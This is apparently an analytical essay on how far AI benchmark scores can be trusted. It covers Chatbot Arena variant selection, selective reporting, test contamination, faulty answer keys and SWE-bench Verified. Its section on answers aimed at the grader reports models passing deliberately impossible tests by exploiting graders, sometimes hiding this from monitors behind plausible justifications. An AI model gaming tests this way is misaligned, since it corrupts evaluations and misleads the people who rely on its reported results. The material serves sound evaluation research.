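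Repeating a test reduces only part of the error. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 ten times on each of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science and still reported a standard error of around 4 points. On two-thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeded either at least 80% of the time or at most 20%, so more attempts would have done little to reduce the error. Most of the uncertainty came from which tasks were included in the benchmark.

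For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reported an error of 1.6 to 2 points, which is about what results from treating all 990 attempts on its 66 tasks as independent. If Anthropic calculated it that way, the figure shows how much the score would vary if the company ran the same tasks again. The error for a claim about command-line work in general would be larger.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, became the most influential ranking based on users' votes. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The organisers then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. It gives each AI model a positive strength π, and the probability that A beats B is

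P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A win against a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win against a weak one, and two models that were never compared directly can be ranked through shared opponents. The published rating is the logarithm of strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate and a 20-point lead to 53%.

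Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some companies could test many unnamed variants at once and publish a score only for the one they chose. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google in tests between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's image leaderboard. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

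Access to the Arena's data was also unequal. The Leaderboard Illusion estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The largest companies had more models on the site, and the Arena showed those models to users more often. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of contests, whereas no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. A company that served its own model also saw every prompt the model received, but a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers could request only a fifth of the data. Old prompts are useful because users repeat them, and 7.3% of the prompts in a December 2024 sample appeared again word for word in January.

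To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o judging the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The training clearly made the model better at Arena-style prompts. The MMLU scores are weaker evidence that it didn't help with anything else, since few people would expect chat data to teach a model more law or chemistry.

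Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals.

LMArena, which operates the Arena, disputed most of the findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models before release. It also put open models' share at 40.9% and said that Singh and colleagues had claimed 8.8%. Singh and colleagues used the 8.8% figure only for models whose code and data are open as well as their weights. Adding the models they classed as open-weight brings their estimate to 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

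LMArena was right that ArenaHard differs from the Arena, since it uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues answer that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings. But that correlation was measured on existing models, and it could weaken for a model trained on Arena prompts. The experiment shows that Arena data can be valuable, but it doesn't measure how many Arena rating points a model would gain from it.

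The argument over publication began with Llama 4. Willison (2025) recounts in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that Meta earned its high place on the leaderboard with a different version of Llama 4 from the one it released to the public, so the rating was not for the model people downloaded.

In its first reply to the study, the Arena said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so that companies cannot simply report their highest test score. Willison objected that this did not address the problem, because a company can test dozens of variants and release the one that scored highest, and only that score then appears on the leaderboard. He asked for a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and all their scores.

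### What selection alone does

Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage of choosing the best of many variants. They report an advantage of about 100 points for ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 in their main text. LMArena replied that the size of the effect came from a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and put the true figure at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

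A simple calculation supports a figure nearer to LMArena's. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what 1,200 votes against well-matched opponents would give. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high. That would imply a 53% win rate against an opponent that is in fact equally good. The overestimate would be about 15 points with ten variants and 22 with 50, and more votes per variant would reduce all three figures.

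A 3-point change in win rate is hard to notice in use, but it can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. Cohere submitted two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is noise. A company with many variants can benefit from this noise by keeping the one that happens to score highest.

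Fresh votes for the same model correct the error. If the original 1,200 votes stay in the calculation, 2,000 new ones would cut the 20-point excess to about 7.5 points. If only the new votes count, the excess disappears on average. LMArena said that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. If a company tested ten or fewer, its model's rating would not be marked, and the company may already have advertised its launch-day rank by the time the new votes arrive.

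When the variants a company tests differ, as they usually do, choosing the highest-scoring one also finds one that voters really prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. New votes will confirm that preference, but they can't show whether it comes from accuracy or from a style that voters like, such as the bulleted lists that Willison says tend to do well.

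### Which results developers choose to show

A developer can also select among benchmarks, by testing a model on many and announcing the flattering results. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared for only one model. The most popular, the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, appeared in 46.8% of the releases, and the tenth most popular in 24.5%.

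Developers also described the same test differently. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a test of coding. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who compared two companies' headline results for reasoning might therefore be comparing different abilities. Developers also wrote or co-wrote 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

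These figures do not prove that companies hid bad results. A model that makes video needs different tests from one that writes code, and new abilities such as planning over many steps need new benchmarks. Baack and colleagues also left out the longer technical documents, where companies may report more scores, and could not see unpublished tests. In their data, however, companies change benchmarks too often for a reader to assume that a missing test was irrelevant. When a company drops a benchmark it featured for its previous model, a reader has reason to look for the new model's score elsewhere.

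### Coding scores from September 2026

In early September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models and reported their scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 67.4%. Marie observes that someone who read only these numbers might conclude that Meta now had the best coding model.

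DeepSWE has a public leaderboard on which, according to Epoch AI, every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, attempts the full set of tasks four times, and fails a task if it runs out of time. The same tasks also run in other harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Harbor, which hosts a page for the benchmark. Tenten, a developer site, reports that Meta used mini-SWE-agent at maximum effort but ran the test itself, so its 75.4% was not a leaderboard result. Anthropic averaged five trials at maximum effort and did not name a harness for this test. OpenAI did not name one in its notes either, and its figure for Fable 5.1 is the same 67.4% that Anthropic had published.

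Even if the models had been tested under identical conditions, these scores would not be enough to rank them reliably. With 113 tasks, a score near 74% has a standard error of about 4 points as an estimate of performance on similar tasks in general. Muse Spark's lead over GPT-6 Astra was smaller than that, at 1.3 points. Its 8-point lead over Fable 5.1 has a standard error of about 6 points if the results are treated as independent, though the true error should be smaller because both models were tested on the same tasks.

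Several of the companies reported scores for the same two older models, and their figures show how much the setup can matter. OSWorld 2.0 tests the use of a computer's screen and applications, and AutomationBench tests business workflows.

| Model and benchmark | Reported by Anthropic | Reported by OpenAI | Reported by Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 (partial credit) | 75.4 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
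| Claude Opus 5, AutomationBench | 26.9 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 19.6 | 18.1 | 46.7 |

OpenAI's footnotes explain part of the OSWorld gap: OpenAI ran a subset of tasks that works without internet access and used the official settings, while Anthropic's report used modified tasks and grading. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* gives scores without describing the test setup. Marie found a separate method note in which Meta says it took rivals' figures from its own tests, official leaderboards or the rivals' reports, but this doesn't explain why the AutomationBench scores in the report are roughly twice as high as everyone else's.

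Combining Meta's and OpenAI's AutomationBench tables would produce a false ranking. Muse Spark 1.3 would rank above GPT-6 Astra, because Meta reports 49.6 for Muse Spark and OpenAI reports 41.4 for Astra. But both companies also tested Opus 5, which scored slightly higher than Muse Spark in Meta's table and 14.5 points lower than Astra in OpenAI's. These results suggest that Astra is well ahead of Muse Spark.

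Disclosed differences in setup can also affect a comparison, but readers can take them into account. On the larger version of FrontierCode, a benchmark that fails code changes that go beyond the assigned task, OpenAI reported 64.5% for Astra and 63.6% for Fable 5.1. According to its footnotes, Astra had an extra instruction to "avoid unrelated cleanup" and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI said that the instruction resembled one in its Codex product and that it had not optimised it for the test. Anthropic had found that Fable 5.1 lost points by making small unrequested edits. An instruction to be brief reduced these edits, but Anthropic used the official setup for its reported score. Given the difference in instructions, a lead of 0.9 points is too small to show that Astra is better. OpenAI also reported each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, which adds a small selection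 effect. For ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzle test, OpenAI changed two settings in the harness.

Scores were still hard to compare in the autumn. LLM Reference, a site that records the conditions behind published scores, lists a DeepSWE score of 75.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot ran in Claude Code. It lists 74.3% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, in a harness that Anthropic did not name.

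Comparing a model with its predecessor from the same company avoids some of these problems. In Meta's table, Muse Spark's DeepSWE score rose from 55.0% in version 1.2 to 75.4% in version 1.3, a gain of more than three standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. But the column headings show that Meta ran the new version at "max" reasoning effort and the old one at "xhigh", a lower setting, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

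## Checking for leaked answers, faulty questions and overused tests

A score can be misleading even when the developer discloses every test condition, because the test may no longer work. Four faults are common, and they require different checks.

| Fault | Effect on scores | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination: the model saw the questions or answers in training | Raises them for the models that saw the test | Search the training data, see whether the model can recite the test, or give it new questions |
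| Wrong or unanswerable questions | Lowers the best score an honest model can reach | Have experts review questions that strong models miss |
| Repeated tuning against one test | Raises them, most of all for the models tuned longest | Give old and new models new questions of the same kind |
| Answers that satisfy the grader without doing the task | Raises them | Read the answers, or set tasks that no honest answer can pass |

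### New questions made by the old recipe

The strongest check is a new test built in the same way as the original, using questions that did not exist when the model was trained, so that neither memorisation nor tuning to those questions could have raised its score. If the new questions are as hard as the old ones, any drop in the model's score beyond chance shows how much leaks and tuning had inflated the original score.

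For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran the ImageNet test that Koyejo cites. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. The team gathered 10,000 new pictures from the same photo site and roughly the same years as the originals, and hired workers on the same online marketplace to check the labels. They also made a new test for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. Researchers had tuned models against both original benchmarks for almost ten years.

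To find out why accuracy fell, Recht and colleagues split the difference into three parts. Let L_S be a model's error rate on the old test and L_S′ its error rate on the new one. Let L_D and L_D′ be the error rates it would have on an unlimited supply of pictures collected in the old way and in the new way. Then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the particular pictures in the old test, the second is the difference in difficulty, and the third is luck in sampling the new pictures. With 10,000 pictures, luck accounts for about one point at most. We can separate tuning from difficulty only by comparing results from many models. If tuning had caused the fall, the later models should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning.

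Models that were more accurate on the original ImageNet test lost slightly less accuracy on the new one. A model's new accuracy was about 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. From AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, to the top model on the old test, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old pictures and 28.2 on the new. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of their candidate pictures, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test.

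Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, and took care to match its difficulty. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and people given 15 minutes solved about four problems from either set. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K's release, also did about equally well on both.

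Some newer models were less accurate on the new problems, by up to 8%. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, whatever its size. The accuracy of the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, hardly fell. For two tests of this size, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so a drop of 6 or 8 points is unlikely to be chance, but a drop of 1 or 2 could easily be.

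Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to lose more points on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised GSM8K. The correlation was moderate, so other causes, such as training data written to resemble GSM8K, may also have contributed. Even the affected models could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

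On ImageNet, all the models' scores fell by similar amounts, so the old test was still a good guide to which model was better and how much the field had improved. On GSM8K, only some models' scores fell, so the old ranking favoured those models over the others. The small drops among leading models don't prove that their training data contained no test questions. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that these models had seen some of the test but could solve such problems anyway. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't fall, and the company is unlikely to have removed test questions from the training data for that model alone.

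Writing a new test is expensive, so some researchers alter existing tasks instead. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark on which several companies reported scores in September 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, in the same harness, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on DeepSWE to 68.0% on MaxxBench, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The paper interprets these drops as a sign of overfitting. But the two models fell by similar amounts and kept their order, as the ImageNet models did, so the altered tasks may simply be harder. The comparison also lacks a model that could not have seen the original test, whereas the GSM1k comparison had GPT-2.

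### Too many tries at one test

ImageNet held up well after years of tuning, but a leaderboard that reports exact scores can become badly misleading, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. Suppose a competition has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. An entrant submits 100 sets of coin flips, reverses each set that scores below half, and then takes a majority vote of the 100 sets on each question. The combined entry will score about 60%, but the entrant would do no better than chance on new questions.

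In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a leaderboard called the Ladder to limit this. It shows an entrant a new score only when a submission beats that entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of two points, the coin-flipping entrant would see perhaps two or three different scores in 100 submissions, and could not tell which of the remaining sets to reverse. Blum and Hardt proved that the best score on such a leaderboard stays close to the entry's true performance even after very many submissions, provided the test is large enough.

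The Ladder works only if the organiser keeps the answers secret. The answers to GSM8K are public, so a developer can score its own models against them as often as it likes, and nobody outside the company knows how often it has.

### How much a leak is worth

Training a model on a test question may not improve its score. To measure the effect, researchers deliberately add a test to one model's training data and compare its score with that of a model trained without the test.

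Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of models trained without any. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to practically zero, so the models had learnt no mathematics.

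More training on fresh text weakened the effect, so it may be smaller in commercial models, which train on far more text than these did. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Even the largest model in the experiment was tiny by commercial standards and could not solve the problems without leaked copies, so the results don't show how much a leak would raise the score of a model that can already do some mathematics.

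Rewording does not always expose a leak. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task offered four values for a missing part of a short program. Only a private record determined which value was right, so a model without that record should score 25%, however skilled it was. For each language, Singh trained two add-ons for each of two models, and gave each add-on the answers to a different half of that language's tasks. Each model therefore had one result with the leak and one without for every task.

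The leak raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points after the tasks were reworded, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after the names and structure of the data were changed. These results probably differ from those of the MATH experiment because a LeakScale model needed to remember only one fact, and the reworded task still contained the label attached to it. A contaminated MATH model had to recite a long solution, and changing the question was enough to disrupt this. Rewording is therefore a poor check for leaked facts, although it works well for detecting recited solutions.

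These gains can't serve as a standard correction for contaminated scores, because the training data repeated each answer 64 times and the effect varied more than threefold between setups.

### Looking for leaks in finished models

Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, so they look for indirect signs of leaked answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tried three methods on MMLU with six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

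In the paper's first experiment, the researchers searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. The figures for single subjects are very rough because each is based on only nine questions, so the 66.7% for philosophy means six questions. A question's presence on the web also doesn't prove that a particular model trained on it. The researchers estimated that contamination added about 4 points to accuracy, but they did not measure this effect; they multiplied accuracy by the contamination rate and by a fixed 0.4.

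The second experiment used 100 other questions. GPT-4o reworded each one, then rewrote it again with the key subject described indirectly instead of named. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones. Memorised wording could explain this, but the rewritten questions may also have been harder or contained mistakes. The paper's averages are also inconsistent: the fall is 7.0 points when averaged by model but 11.5 when averaged by subject. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely above guessing and far below much weaker models, which points to a fault in the scoring.

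In the third experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar hid either a wrong answer option or a word of the question and asked the model to fill it in. They flagged 72.5% of questions on average. This test is too lenient as a measure of memorisation, because a reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and can work out the fourth option after seeing "True, True", "False, False" and "True, False". Models reproduced a hidden option exactly in 14.2% of cases, which is better evidence of memorisation, though some of those will also be guesses.

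A stricter method is to look for test questions that a model produces unprompted. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* applied it to four base models (models that have finished pretraining but not post-training). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with its options and the official answer. No part of that question was in the prompt, so a match is hard to explain unless the model had already seen the test.

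Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a typing error from the original. It also recited 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K. A low figure doesn't rule out leaked questions, because the method misses any that a model has memorised but doesn't write out word for word.

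Estimates for MMLU depend heavily on the method. One comes from *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that uses language models to look for flaws in multiple-choice questions.

| How researchers looked for contamination | Share of MMLU questions flagged |
|---|---|
| Model recites the full question and answer (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*) | under 0.1% to 6.9%, depending on the model |
| Web search finds question and answer (Reddy M and Karmakar) | 13.8% |
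| Automated review of the questions (*BenchMarker*) | 45% |
| Model fills in a hidden word or option (Reddy M and Karmakar) | 72.5% |

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also recalculates each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every recited question as wrong. ERNIE drops from 85.2 to 68.6 and from first place to last. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base loses 5 points, and the other two models lose less than 2 each. The adjusted score is a lower bound because it gives a model no credit for recited questions it could have solved anyway.

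ERNIE's GSM8K results show how large that difference could be. The adjustment cuts its score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions could still earn credit, so the model must have answered about 86% of those correctly. The equivalent figure on OpenBookQA is 97%. Either ERNIE could solve most of these questions without the leak, or its training data also included the questions it did not reproduce. Testing it on new questions would help distinguish between these explanations.

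### Errors in the questions and the answer key

If 5% of a benchmark's questions have the wrong answer in the key, a model that makes no mistakes will score about 95%. More generally, let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and g the chance that it gives the key's answer on a faulty one. Its expected score is

a(1 − e) + ge.

If e is 5%, a model that never gives a wrong answer scores 95.0%. A weaker model that gets 98% of the sound questions right and has memorised half of the key's wrong answers scores 95.6%. Errors in the key can therefore reverse a ranking when scores are near the maximum. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier revision of GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place among the models compared.

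Truong and colleagues look for faulty questions in the pattern of models' answers. They assume that a benchmark measures one ability, and that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the gap between its ability and the question's difficulty. Models that get one question right should then tend to get the others right. When strong models miss a question that weaker ones answer correctly, the answer key may be wrong. The method is less reliable for a benchmark that mixes several abilities, because a sound question can then look faulty.

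Reviewers, including doctors for the medical tests, checked the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. In the worst benchmark, 84% of the 50 had real faults. Some faulty questions referred to a photograph that the benchmark did not include, and one Thai question was wrong because software had misread a 7 as a 3.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents these results as rates of invalid questions, ranging from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K. The figures are probably counts out of 50 questions. A share of 50 questions is always an even percentage, but the AI Index chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. Also, 42 out of 50 is 84%, the highest figure that Truong and colleagues report. The results don't give error rates for whole benchmarks, because the reviewers saw only the questions most likely to be faulty. If 42% of GSM8K were invalid, models that hadn't seen the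 answers could hardly score much above 58%, yet the best models had passed 95% by June 2024.

More realistic estimates of the share of faulty questions in GSM8K are between 5% and 10%. Truong and colleagues cite about 5% from the earlier revision. That revision labels 88 of the 997 questions they used (8.8%) as invalid, and their own reviewer found 16 more. The highest achievable score is therefore probably between 90% and 95%, or a little higher if models guess the intended reading of some ambiguous questions. A two-point difference between models at that level is almost no evidence of a difference in arithmetic ability. *BenchMarker* flags 84% of MMLU, but it also counts breaches of the rules for writing good exam questions, and a badly written question can still have the right answer.

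The program that marks the answers can also limit the highest score a model can reach. When Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 GSM8K questions, they found problems with about 30, nearly all caused by the grader rather than the question. For example, it marked "$7.00" wrong because the key had "7". Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used harness gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%, until they helped its developers correct it in 2025. Running the official answers through the grader is an easy test, and any score below 100% means the grader needs fixing.

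### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified had both leaked answers and faulty questions. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, used real bug reports from 12 public Python projects. A model is given a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. Many of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers checking each one, and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Companies began to routinely include their scores on it when they announced new models.

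In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the models' limitations or faults in the remaining problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

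In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One set of tests called a function by a name that the bug report never mentioned, so a working repair failed if it used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

The faults affect about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the maximum score would be about 84%, 3 points above the best score at the time. A model could still exceed that by guessing or remembering the name or feature that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included the fact that a later version of the software had added a particular option, which the tests required but the bug report did not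 request.

OpenAI then tested for leaks more directly by giving GPT-5 the problems and their official repairs, and having it prompt three other models over 15 turns to find out what they had memorised. Because GPT-5's prompts could reveal the answers, a separate model checked the conversations for hints. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised or how many points this added to its score.

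OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work. That is fair for a rise from 80% to 84%, but it goes too far for weaker models. A rise from 30% to 60% would have to include many sound problems, and only very extensive leaks could explain all of it. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still runs 484 of its 500 tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model that could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But SWE-bench Pro also uses public code, so its solutions can enter training data too.

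### Answers aimed at the grader

A model can also pass a test by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task, and ordinary scores don't distinguish the two. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that they could detect this. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were wrong. A solution that followed the instructions would fail the tests, so any pass counted as cheating.

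GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one altered version of SWE-bench and 54% in another. It passed 2.9% in an altered version of LiveCodeBench, whose tasks are shorter and self-contained. More capable models generally cheated more often, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less often than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The models in this experiment could see and edit the tests, which the real benchmark hides, so these rates don't mean that GPT-5 cheated on 54% or 76% of the ordinary SWE-bench tasks it passed. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the rate fell almost to zero, though the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. On another version of LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's rate was 92% with a loosely worded prompt and 1% with a strict one. Two developers using different harnesses could therefore get very different amounts of cheating from the same model.

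Using another model as a monitor catches only some of the cheating. Claude models detected 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks, where the cheating model's output sometimes included a plausible engineering justification.

Hiding the tests gives less protection if a model has already learnt their contents. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has hidden tests, compared with one task (1.6%) for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A language model counted these cases, and some of the requirements may have been guesses. For example, on a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test enforced, but any harmony textbook gives similar ranges.

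In an earlier report, which the paper was meant to reproduce, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules. Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule. This is harder to explain as guesswork, because a model that was only guessing what a sensible test would require should have followed the new instruction.

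## Testing whether a gain carries over to other tasks

A model can earn a high score on a sound test, without leaked answers or tricks, because it was trained heavily on that kind of task. Researchers use a transfer test to find out whether that training also improved its performance on other tasks. They train a copy of a model on task A, then test both the copy and the original model on tasks B, C and D, which the extra training did not cover. If the copy also does better than the original on those tasks, the gain has transferred.

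Researchers have to compare the trained model with the original, because models from different companies also differ in size, data and age, and any of these could explain why one did better. They need to test both versions with the same prompts and harness. The other tasks should range from very similar to A to very different, since a model trained to fix Python programs may get better at writing Python without getting better at law. Researchers also have to read the wrong answers, because a model that has learned a new answer format can fail every question on an automatically graded test and still be able to solve them.

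### Seven models trained for SWE-bench

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gains carried over to other tasks in seven public models that other groups had trained for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each model started from one of three Qwen models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. The groups had reported that the training raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by 13 to 33 points.

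About 46% of SWE-bench Verified comes from one project, Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. The researchers therefore made three new tasks from 359 methods (short named pieces of a program) in Django's code. In method generation, the model writes a missing method from a description. In method completion, it is given the first half of a method and writes the rest. In program repair, it is given a file with one broken method and the error report it causes, and must find and fix the fault. The researchers used Django's own tests to check whether the code worked. Anything the models had learnt about Django, or about programming in general, should have helped with all three tasks. For a comparison further from Django, the researchers added 341 self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench.

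The table gives each model's change in percentage points from its starting model.

| Trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
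| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons outside SWE-bench and rose in the other ten. Most of the declines were in completion and repair, where six of the seven models got worse. In method generation, six of the seven improved slightly. The paper's text says that five of the seven models got worse on most of the tests, but its table shows that four did, and that two others got worse on half the tests and better on the other half.

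The small gains and falls are weak evidence. On 359 methods, a score of 64% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the researchers ran each test once. Four of the six gains in method generation also share a starting score, so if that score was low by chance, all four models would seem to have improved. A fall of 33 or 48 points is far too large to be due to chance.

Many of the largest losses came from formatting. SWE-agent-LM-7B had learnt to wrap its code in markers meant for an agent's software, so the grader could not run its answers for 113 methods that its starting model had got right. Over the three Django tasks, formatting problems caused 47.2% of the new failures, and programming mistakes caused the rest. The other models' average score on these tasks fell from 53.7% to 50.0%, so the typical model became slightly worse at related tasks while improving greatly on SWE-bench.

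The models had learnt to work as agents, opening files and running commands over many steps, but the Django tasks allowed a single reply and no tools. To check how much this mattered, Shibaev and colleagues repeated method generation inside an agent harness limited to ten steps. SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 39.6% there and its starting model 8.6%, so the training had clearly taught it something it could use on a new task. But the starting model scored 64.1% with no harness, and the trained model needed a limit of 75 steps to reach 63.5%. Much of its gain on SWE-bench was therefore probably skill at operating as an agent, which is valuable to a customer who wants an agent but is different from knowing more about programming.

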